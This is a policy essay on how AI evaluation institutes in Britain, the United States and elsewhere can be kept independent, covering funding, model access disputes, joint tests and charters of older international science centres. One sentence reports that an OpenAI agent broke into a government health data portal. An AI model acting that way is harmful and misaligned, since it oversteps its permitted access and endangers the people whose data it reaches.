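Britain had renamed its own institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that the British and American governments were dropping a field of expertise as well as the word. The British institute's public material stopped mentioning unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare, and "societal impacts" became "societal resilience". The technology secretary at the time questioned whether its staff should study bias, discrimination or freedom of expression. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected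 of outside scientists who work with the American centre.

Narrowing an evaluation body's remit is a very effective way for a government to avoid unwelcome findings. If a chatbot used by welfare offices treats some applicants worse than others, a body confined to security will probably never investigate it, and no minister will have to suppress a report. Elected governments are entitled to decide what their own offices study, and a small institute that focuses on bioweapons and cyberattacks may do better work than one that covers everything. But an externally supervised body's list of subjects would need as much protection as its director's job.

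### Money

The American centre's regular funding is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. Transformer estimates that the British institute, which reports £66 million a year, has almost six times as much money as the American centre and more than three times as many staff.

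The funding gap between the British and American institutes predates the current Trump administration. When the institutes started, Britain gave its own £100 million, which TIME put at roughly ten times the American budget. The American centre's low budget is therefore poor evidence that the administration has punished it. No source reports that either government cut its institute's funding after a finding.

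A poorly funded testing body may be easier to pressure, since it cannot afford much computing or many researchers whom AI companies also want to hire. Congress could increase the centre's funding, but slowly. In July, according to Transformer, the House bill to give the centre a legal basis could raise its funding only to $20 million, because of a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. A broader draft by Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed $100 million.

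The House bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, because promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger. They considered the departments of Energy, War and State instead. All three answer to the president, so a move might reduce commercial pressure on the centre without making it more independent of the White House.

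### The White House's request to withhold models from Britain

In June 2026 the US administration started to control who could use new American models. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes the order and a letter from five senators who called the administration's approach to access limits "ad hoc and unpredictable". A block on foreign use of Anthropic's models lasted nearly three weeks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in late June the White House asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, the first request of its kind before a release. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier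 AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a transfer of power from the AI companies to the government.

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. The request is therefore better supported than most of the claims about the American centre, though the officials who confirmed it were not named.

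The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The day before this was reported, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June. If a new model can find unrepaired security holes, a government has reason to fix its own before more people get the model.

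Politics may also have influenced the request. That same week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promoted his country's institute at the United Nations as a leader in AI safety and proposed a single set of global standards. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". No public evidence shows that this disagreement prompted the request, and given the June restrictions, something similar might have happened anyway.

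### What Britain lost, and how access returned

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model that British testers are definitely known to have missed. The company had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so Britain was not singled out. When Anthropic announced the model, it promised to widen access at home and abroad in coordination with the US government, according to the Greek news site Enikos.

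OpenAI's part is less clear. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee earlier in September. That test is hard to reconcile with the American official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model, unless Washington had already cleared Astra or made its request later. On 22 September the two companies launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) interpreted the request as covering these too and counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI would not comment.

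De Zoete assured the committee that the institute could still test a range of models representing jumps in capability across the industry. That is a fair answer for capabilities, because leading models tend to improve at similar things, but a weaker one for safeguards, because each company builds its own. An evaluator who tests how well GPT-6 Astra refuses to help with a cyberattack learns little about whether Mythos 5.1 would refuse.

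The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, and that developers could again give British testers early access without defying the administration (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The newspaper credited lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also reports. Narayan himself credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

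On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute was also testing Mythos 5.1. Reports of the September request had named two companies, neither of them Google. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything else.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The institute already lacked Mythos 5.1 when de Zoete wrote to Parliament, so the gap for that model was longer. Even 17 days can matter for pre-release testing, because a developer may launch on schedule before the testers have caught up.

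### Pressure from the developers' home state

The pressure in this dispute came from the United States, the developers' home state. The British government did not interfere with its institute, and it used diplomacy to get the models back. The outcome depended on what the US government wanted and on how much the two companies feared displeasing it.

External supervisors could have done little to help if they could only punish the host government. Withdrawing their grants to Britain would have hurt the institute without influencing the White House. They could have lobbied Washington too, and several governments asking together might have got an answer sooner. But the administration might have seen a body with officials from a dozen countries on its board as a bigger security risk and held out longer.

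The dispute also complicates the case for keeping an evaluation body at a distance from its host. Narayan could raise the matter with American officials because Britain had other dealings with them and could invite them to meet the king. A body without a government's support would have had only the companies' goodwill and its own reputation to rely on. But a host that has just obtained a favour from Washington has a new reason to avoid embarrassing American firms, and it may want its testers to be tactful for a while. No evidence has emerged that British ministers asked for this.

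### Whether a legal right to models would help

A House of Commons committee proposed new legislation in 2026. In its report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, the committee praised the institute's expertise but concluded that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation. According to a summary by SCL, a British technology-law association, the report lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models and the absence of independent checks on developers' safety claims.

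The committee recommended creating a separate regulator rather than turning the institute into one. The regulator would be able to demand independent verification, pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

Separating the testers from the enforcers could protect the testers somewhat. The regulator would need the institute's results and would notice if a report failed to arrive, so it would be harder to suppress one quietly. But companies and ministers would also have stronger reasons to influence a finding that could keep a model off the British market than one that could only embarrass its developer. None of the ten weaknesses the committee listed concerns the government's own power over the institute's director,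 budget or publications.

The law would also have limited force against a foreign government. Britain could bar a company from selling a model there until the institute had tested it, which would give OpenAI or Anthropic a commercial reason to hand it over, but the White House could still ask them not to. A developer that depends on American export decisions and federal contracts might well give up British sales for a few months to keep its own government's favour. The threat would also do little before a model goes on sale, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations when the institute wanted it. The committee seems to have recognised that domestic law would not be enough, because it also asked ministers to make international cooperation on model access one of their aims for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

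## Who controls joint international AI testing and pooled research funds

National AI institutes already share some work across borders and have published three joint tests of AI models since 2024. The British institute also runs a research fund with foreign backers and houses staff of the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI research with advisers from 29 countries. None of these arrangements gives outsiders a formal say over a national institute. But the participants in each had to decide who chooses the work, who pays for it and who controls the equipment, and an internationally supervised evaluation body would face the same questions.

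### Two kinds of authority

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides power over an evaluation into design authority, which is control over what gets tested and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. It also splits design authority in two. Whoever decides what counts as harm and how to score it has authority over the framework, while an institute that adds tasks or languages under someone else's rules has authority only over content.

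Under the study's definition, an evaluator is independent if it can use its own judgement and publish without undue influence from AI developers or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It must also be able to run and repeat its tests and continue operating over time. The definition doesn't include host governments, so the study cannot show whether any government pressured its own testers. The study is still relevant to external supervision because the host would often supply the computers and obtain the models, while foreign supervisors chose the tests.

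Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, at least in part | Others | Kenya's institute in the joint tests |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or there is none | AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group testing speech recognition |
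| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in a 2025 test of AI agents |

Foreign supervisors who chose the tests but relied on the host's computers would be in the second row. The host could delay their tests by saying that no computing time was available until autumn, even though it could not rewrite the questions.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues first applied the scheme to African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They classified four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

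Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their design and infrastructure. Sunbird AI studied how much recorded speech a recognition system needs. The study used about 20 hours of processor time, which a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for. SAfriSenti, a South African university project, collected more than 115,000 tweets to test how well models recognise sentiment in five languages. It used university computers and some paid cloud services.

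Projects that controlled their design but not their infrastructure were at most partly independent. For example, the African research community Masakhane designed Uhura, which tests models on science questions and truthfulness in six African languages. Masakhane ran the tests through OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services with free credits from OpenAI, and several of Uhura's co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its results freely, but either company could have ended the team's access to its models.

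More hardware would not have solved every problem. In a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and ten co-authors from African institutions were credited with collecting images. The analysis was done in Spain on a single consumer-grade graphics card. According to Adan and colleagues, the African sites lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

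Twelve projects are too few for a statistical result, and the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because an evaluator without computers will always score badly if independence requires being able to run its own tests. The more informative finding is that no project made up for missing infrastructure with control over design.

The results also depend on how funding is classified. Adan and colleagues count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource because the foundation cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. But Sunbird will need its grant renewed, and a stricter rule would leave only SAfriSenti in the top group. Their treatment of computing credits from companies also looks inconsistent. They say such credits give an evaluator partial control, and they code Lelapa AI, a South African company with free Microsoft credits, as having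 partial control. Yet they code AfroBench's infrastructure as external, although it relied on Google and OpenAI credits. This doesn't change the main finding, since both projects reached only partial independence. Studies of earmarked funding cover far more cases and are better suited to testing whether donors steer the organisations they fund.

### Who ran the models in the joint tests

To check whether these patterns were limited to poor countries, Adan and colleagues also examined the international network's joint tests. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The second, in February 2025, had separate parts on languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, models that use tools such as email or payment services to carry out tasks.

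Ten members and three tests would have given the researchers 30 records to code, but the United States was absent from the third test, which left 29. The report on the pilot names only its three leads, so the table shows what each institute did in the two later tests.

| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led one part, ran models | Led one part, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led one part, ran models | Led one part, ran models |
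| Japan | Helped to lead one part, ran models | Translation, labelling, analysis |
| Australia | Ran models, commented on analysis | Ran models, added new measures |
| France | Supplied a benchmark, labelling, analysis | Ran models, wrote new tasks |
| South Korea | Translation, labelling, analysis | Ran models with varied settings |
| EU AI Office | Discussion and comments | Ran models, analysis |
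| Canada | Translation, labelling, analysis | Translation, labelling, analysis |
| Kenya | Labelling, analysis | Wrote new tasks, translation, labelling, analysis |
| United States | Commented on analysis | Did not take part |

In every test, the lead institutes also ran the models. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running any. Canada translated material, labelled the models' answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did for Kiswahili. Since Canada is a rich country, national income alone cannot explain who runs the models.

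These records come entirely from published documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's. They also can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a bigger role. Japan's institute helped to lead the language test and ran models of its own in February 2025, but has no documented runs in July. It is unlikely to have lost the ability in five months, which suggests that at least some of the division of work was voluntary or practical.

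Some institutes repeated part of the lead institute's testing to check its work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Australia then repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Repeating tests in this way would also make tampering riskier for a host government, because a second institute could notice that the host's scores did not match its own.

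Such checks are easy with open-weight models. With an unreleased model, the second institute would also need access, and the White House's request to withhold models from Britain showed how quickly a foreign institute can lose it.

The joint tests also avoided publishing findings that could hurt a particular company. The language report names its two models but conceals which model got which scores, and the report on agents identifies its models only as A and B. Governments may find it much harder to share control over a test that could embarrass one of their own companies.

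### Kenya's part in the test of AI agents

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 test in enough detail to follow Kenya's contribution step by step. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity.

Singapore's part used 156 tasks in each language, most of them from public collections. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would need to attempt them. It also translated the material into Kiswahili. Singapore then ran the tests on Moonshot, its testing platform, and sent the results to the other institutes with a guide to labelling them.

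Kenyan staff labelled the Kiswahili results, and two other AI models also scored them. Singapore led the analysis. The Kenyans helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests and co-authored the report.

Kenya had a larger role than in February, when it only labelled and analysed Kiswahili answers. Adan and colleagues still rate its independence as minimal, because Singapore set the framework and ran Kenya's tasks. Of the four non-lead institutes that helped substantially with the design, only Kenya's did not run models.

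That rating seems a little harsh. Seah and colleagues used the human labels, not the automated scores, to calculate how often the agents behaved safely. Kenyan staff therefore had a real say over whether an agent passed in Kiswahili, though they followed Singapore's guide. An arrangement like this also limits any one host's influence, because a host would have to pressure labellers in several countries to change the overall result.

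Kenya had much less influence over the automated judges. Their verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and they were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the judges supports only English, according to its developer. Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes best placed to notice such failures had the least control over the scoring tools, although the records cannot show that this lack of control caused the failures.

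France's institute had its own infrastructure, so it could test its doubts about the instructions for the judges. Its testers thought the instructions included an unnecessary question, which asked the judge to identify the type of task even though the organisers already knew it. They wrote different instructions and tried them on the whole set of tasks with a model they ran themselves. No document shows that Kenya had the means to test similar doubts, if it had any.

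Kenya could in principle repeat parts of this work, because one of the two agents was an open-weight model and the data from the earlier language test are public. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing resources of its own.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. They also recommend that participants get direct access to computing power and models under written, multi-year terms, and be free to publish separately. Kenya did not get direct access and only partly met the conditions on design.

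For a body with external supervisors, the right to publish separately could be the most valuable of these. If Canadian and Japanese testers had run the same tests as their British colleagues, a minister in London could delay the British report but not theirs. But more people would have access to dangerous capabilities. Developers might refuse to grant that access, and the White House would probably object too.

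### Joint testing since 2025

As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint test after July 2025. The network has remained closely tied to the national institutes. Its chair fell vacant when Elizabeth Kelly resigned as head of the American institute, and in July 2025 the members elected Oliver Ilott, then director of the British one, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. A government whose institute director chairs the network can therefore unseat the chair by replacing that director.

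In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments and nine companies agreed in November 2026 to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. A standard format would make it easier to notice when an expected result is missing. But the declaration contains no procedure for deciding what is sensitive, so each government presumably decides for itself. Britain, Japan and Canada signed, but the United States, Singapore and Kenya did not. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google.

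### The Alignment Project

The British institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The project has more than £15 million in backing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Private investors could also put money into start-ups working on the problem.

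The institute leads the project with the help of an advisory board. At the launch, the board had seven members, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser and a researcher from Google DeepMind, none of whom represented a government. The launch announcement has no rules on who appoints the board or chooses the winning proposals. The institute probably does both as the project's leader, but the backers could have a larger role under unpublished agreements.

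Canada might have some informal influence over which research gets funded, since the institute presumably wants it to contribute again. To have formal leverage, Canada would need something more, such as a clause that stops its payments if a British minister blocks a test report.

Even then, the threat to withdraw funding would be weak. The British government pays for the institute, so if every outside backer left, the institute would lose part of a research programme but keep its testing budget. The loss would hurt the researchers who receive the grants more than the ministers the threat was meant to influence.

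The institute tests Anthropic's models while Anthropic helps pay for research that the institute manages, which creates a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that this has made any test more lenient. A supervised evaluation body could avoid this conflict by keeping its research fund in a separate organisation.

The British institute still hosts the project. There is no sign that the outside backers had any say in the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

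### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has much clearer rules. It reviews published research rather than testing models, so it is not an evaluation body, but it is the best example in AI of a national government hosting work that belongs, at least politically, to many countries. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety asked for the report, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it.

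The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out procedures under which the chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Participating countries nominate an expert panel, which comments on drafts. If panel members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. This lets governments register disagreement without giving any of them a veto.

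The panel mixes academics with serving officials. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, China's nominee in July 2025 was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was a Sony executive, Britain's was the science ministry's chief scientific adviser, and the American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department.

By the second edition, in February 2026, the United States was no longer among the nominating countries. Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report, which came out with the support of 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. This is evidence that a powerful member can leave without stopping publication. However, the US government did not host the report and was not known to fund it, and the writers did not need its permission to read public research. A US withdrawal could do much more harm to an evaluation body waiting for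 access to an American company's unreleased model.

Britain's influence runs mainly through the secretariat. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists nine secretariat staff from the British institute and five from Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat handles the recruitment of writers, convenes the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the edits. It also advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers.

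Secretariat officials can affect a document without formally deciding anything. For example, if a panel member objects to a paragraph about government surveillance two days before the deadline, an official could describe the objection to the chair as serious or as minor. Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writers had full discretion over the content, and no one has reported that British officials overrode them.

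One change in the report's scope does resemble a shift in the host's own priorities. The first edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, but the second concentrated on risks from the most advanced AI. The British institute had also turned away from subjects such as bias a year earlier. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since Bengio made the change after extensive consultation and reasonably explains that a narrower report would complement the work of a new UN scientific panel.

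The chair's position has little formal protection. The procedures give him wide powers but do not specify who appoints or dismisses a chair, or how long one serves. When the first edition came out, the UK government (2025) announced that Bengio would continue as chair for that year. His reputation is probably his best protection, because removing a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, over politically awkward text would attract wide attention. A less famous successor would have the same formal powers but could be much easier to replace.

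Neither the procedures nor the 2026 edition gives a budget. Britain commissioned the work and supplies most of the listed secretariat staff, so it evidently pays much of the cost, while Mila's share is unclear. The participating countries do not appear to be able to influence the secretariat through funding. If they were unhappy with how Britain ran it, they could withdraw their nominees or ask for a different host.

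Britain agreed in January 2025 to provide the secretariat only until the countries settled on a "suitable long-term international home". The latest edition still came from the British institute and Mila, and the countries have not chosen a permanent home since.

The UN panel is one possible host for the existing report. The General Assembly created the panel, so no single country could close it down, and according to Mila, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa led the work on its first report in 2026. However, its members would have to work under an organisation that includes every government with an interest in the findings. The British Crown owns the copyright in the existing report, but the licence already lets others reuse nearly all of the text. A new host would mainly need to find money and experienced staff, and to decide whether the chair should keep the final say.

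## What charters, host agreements and European law can guarantee

The procedures of the International AI Safety Report do not specify who can dismiss its chair. Some older scientific institutions have much more detailed founding texts. These are good evidence of what governments will promise to a body on their own territory, but they do not show whether a government kept its promise, so each institution's later history matters as much as the wording.

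Three centres were each based in one country but run partly by foreigners. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste offers training and research facilities, mainly to scientists from developing countries, under an agreement between Italy, UNESCO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded near Vienna in 1972, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War to study shared problems such as energy and pollution. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, with money from the United States, the European Union, Japan and others.

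Theoretical physics rarely causes conflict with the Italian government, so the Trieste centre's long survival is weak evidence that its charter would withstand a serious dispute. The Moscow centre is a closer comparison for AI evaluation because its work involved its host's security establishment.

The table compares the main terms. The Trieste details come from the IAEA's *Text of the Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1996), and those for the Austrian institute come from McDonald's *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998). The last column uses the Council of the European Union's *Agreement Continuing the International Science and Technology Center* (2015), a pre-signature version of the treaty under which the Moscow centre moved to Kazakhstan.

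| | ICTP, Trieste | IIASA, Austria | ISTC, Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Italy and two UN organisations | Scientific institutions from each country | Governments and the EU |
| Voting | Two-thirds majority | Effective veto for East and West (1972) | Consensus |
| Who appoints the head | UNESCO's director-general | The council | Not specified in the treaty |
| What the host provides | Most of the budget | A site, funds and tax privileges | A building, utilities and security |

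### Legal personality

A body with legal personality can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A unit inside a ministry usually cannot, so the ministry owns the unit's computers, signs its agreements and keeps both if it closes the unit. An AI evaluation body's most important contracts would be those with developers, which give it access to models. If the body itself has signed them, a minister cannot transfer that access to a friendlier agency by reorganising a department.

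The Moscow centre had legal standing outside Russia as well as inside it. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3956/92* (1992) gives the centre legal personality in a separate article. So when Russia left, it could close the Moscow office but not the organisation.

The Trieste centre gets similar protection by belonging to a larger institution. Under the 1993 agreement, UNESCO took over the centre's property and debts from the IAEA, and the centre's IAEA employees became UNESCO staff. An Italian minister who seized the centre's computers would be taking them from a UN agency. But the centre is also affected by UNESCO's budget troubles and politics.

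IIASA's founders avoided a treaty because West Germany and the United States would not sign one alongside East Germany. Academies and similar institutions became the members instead of governments. Avoiding a treaty also helped Austria become the host instead of France, because Austria was offering exemptions from tax and customs that France could have matched only through a formal agreement between governments.

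### Immunity for staff, money and records

Under the 2015 ISTC text, the host cannot arrest or prosecute the centre's personnel for anything they say, write or do in their official capacity. A similar clause would protect an AI tester whose report on a domestic model broke the host's secrecy law. The centre's property is also immune from the host's courts unless the centre waives that immunity.

But the treaty does not require the host to extend these protections to its own nationals or permanent residents, who could make up most of an AI evaluation body's technical staff. A local engineer who ran a test could lose her security clearance or face charges, even though a foreign deputy director would be protected. A better clause would protect the official work of staff of any nationality and leave local staff otherwise subject to local law.

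An evaluation body's agreement with its host needs a separate clause on records. When the Moscow office closed, documents about the centre's work in Russia went to two Russian archives, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The notice gives no reason, and the parties may all have been content with this. A similar transfer could be disastrous for an AI evaluation body, because its files would include working methods for getting dangerous instructions out of models, developers' confidential documents and the names of the staff behind each finding. The 2015 treaty protects "assets and property" in general terms but has no rule about where the files go if the centre leaves. An evaluation agreement could require encrypted copies in another country and specify who gets the originals.

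Privileges can also turn a host against the body. Russian officials and security agencies complained for years about the Moscow centre's tax-free status and worried that it exposed the country to military and commercial espionage, as WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* recounts. A host's security service might well have the same concerns about foreigners with immunity who test unreleased AI models.

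### Board seats and voting

Trieste's steering committee has one representative each from Italy, UNESCO and the IAEA, plus the director, who chairs it. It can add members from countries or institutions that contribute a lot. If only the original four vote, a two-thirds majority requires three votes, so Italy cannot block a work programme that the others support. Each contributor must agree to any decision about the size of its own contribution, so Italy controls how much it pays without controlling the research. This arrangement seems sensible for an AI evaluation body too, as long as the host cannot use its control over funding to reopen decisions about research.

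The 2015 ISTC treaty is much more favourable to the host. Its board decides by consensus, and each project also needs written approval from the state where the work will take place. That was probably unavoidable for a centre that sends foreign auditors into former weapons laboratories. The same approval rule in AI evaluation would let a government refuse a test of its own leading company's model. Consensus would also let any member protect a director who had become too obedient to the host.

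At IIASA, the negotiators first agreed on a four-fifths majority and later on a formula requiring support from three-quarters of the founding members. Both rules gave each Cold War bloc an effective veto. Nearly all the council's later decisions were unanimous, though the vetoes probably encouraged members to look for compromises. Austria has no special control over the council. In 2018 its representative automatically held one of the nine seats on the executive committee as the host's member, according to IIASA's *Governance*.

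An AI evaluation body could use different voting rules for different decisions. Its members could require unanimity to narrow its mandate and a simple majority to approve the year's tests, with no vote on the results.

### Appointing and removing the director

In Trieste, the steering committee recommends candidates for director, and UNESCO's director-general appoints one of them for five years after consulting the IAEA and Italy. Italy has a voice at both stages but cannot choose a director alone. The term is renewable, so a director who wants to stay must satisfy the committee and UNESCO, though not Italy in particular. The agreement has no rule on dismissal, which leaves the matter to UNESCO. An AI evaluation body would need such a rule, given how quickly the White House removed Collin Burns from the American centre. The rule could limit dismissal to serious misconduct or incapacity and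 require the supervisors' consent.

The power to hire staff can matter as much as the director's own position. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted national quotas at IIASA and a strong say over which of their citizens worked there. The Western side wanted the director to decide, and largely won. But the charter required two-thirds of the researchers to come from member countries and gave each member institution a right to at least one researcher from among its nominees.

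Practice took a few years to catch up. Howard Raiffa, the first director, could at first recruit Soviet researchers only from the Soviet member organisation's lists. If he rejected everyone on a list, the organisation did not have to add more names. By the end of his term in 1975, these lists were gone. McDonald attributes part of the improvement to Soviet self-interest, because unqualified people did not last at the institute and brought little useful knowledge home.

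Small administrative rules also caused trouble. Every cheque Raiffa signed needed a second signature from his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow. Raiffa worked around this by using a discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation, and the council later repaid what he spent. A host could slow down an AI evaluation body with a similar rule, for example by requiring a ministry to approve each rental of computing power.

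Another reason for leaving appointments to the director was to make it harder for intelligence agencies to place people at IIASA. Suspicion remained, and in 1981 a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned. IIASA's main defence was to have no secrets. It did no confidential research, and Raiffa never locked his office. AI testers cannot copy this, because they handle unreleased models and dangerous results.

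### Funding for several years

The Trieste agreement sets minimum contributions based on a 1990 exchange of letters. UNESCO and the IAEA must pay at least the 1990 amount adjusted for inflation, but only if their governing bodies approve the money. Italy's minimum does not depend on such approval, but it is not adjusted for inflation. With inflation at 2% a year, a fixed sum loses about a third of its value in 20 years, so Italy could meet its obligation while the centre shrank. Italy has nevertheless continued to fund the centre, and its Permanent Mission to the UN still described the country as the main funder in 2025.

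A minimum budget for AI evaluation would need an index other than ordinary inflation, which has little to do with the cost of testing the latest models. That cost depends on the size of the models, the price of computing and the length of the tasks. The host could promise enough computing time to run an agreed set of tests on the most capable current models, and an outside panel could set the amount each year.

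The other two centres had less protection. IIASA's founders agreed that the United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third of a $3 million budget and that the remaining members would split the rest equally, but nobody could make a member pay its share. The 2015 ISTC treaty sets no minimum contributions. Funders choose which projects to support and can end a project if its terms are broken. The parties promise only to review their commitments and payments after two years.

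### The right to publish

At IIASA, the Eastern bloc and Japanese members wanted member organisations to approve publications in advance. The members compromised on a disclaimer describing each publication as the independent view of its authors, so governments could disown a paper and no longer needed to censor it.

The disclaimer would be less useful for AI evaluation, because a regulator deciding whether to accept a test result wants the whole institution to stand behind it, and some details have to stay secret. A publication clause would therefore have to list the kinds of material that may be removed, such as instructions for making a weapon, and set a deadline for the review. If the host missed the deadline, the body could publish. The clause could also require the body to announce any removal and who requested it, so that readers would know about the gap. Neither the Trieste agreement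 nor the 2015 ISTC treaty has anything like this. The ISTC treaty leaves the dissemination of project results to guidelines that the board adopts.

Even a generous right to publish does not protect the choice of subject. In 1974 Raiffa proposed a summer exercise on models relevant to the Law of the Sea negotiations, including the economics of mining metals from the seabed. IIASA's council rejected the proposal as too political. The institute also favoured long-range problems, partly because its founders thought governments would be less likely to interfere with such work. An AI evaluation body cannot avoid interference this way, because its most useful findings are about products that companies are selling or about to release.

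### When a member government leaves

IIASA survived losing the American government's support in the early 1980s. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed halving the budget of the National Science Foundation's international division, which then dropped IIASA. The stated reasons were other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress disagreed and restored the funds for 1982. The administration cut them again the following year and added national security to its reasons. Congress doubted the evidence but deferred to the president on national security.

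The National Academy of Sciences, the American member, reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay in the institute. In March 1982 the president's science adviser confirmed that the government was withdrawing all support, citing Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland. The academy left at the end of the year.

Because IIASA's members were institutions rather than governments, another American institution could take the vacant place. Former directors and other supporters organised a search, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, became the member on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million for that year, 57% of its dues. The Soviet member organisation paid as much as it had the year before.

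The withdrawal still did lasting damage. Britain's Royal Society left, and its intended successor could not find the money. French support declined until the council ended France's membership in 1993. The Soviet government decided to leave in 1982 and changed its mind only after senior officials lobbied for the institute. From 1984 the American government was again willing to consider paying for individual projects, but each proposal took 14 or 15 months to review, partly because of security checks. By 1987 the American contribution was about half of what it should have been, and other members wanted the same reduction.

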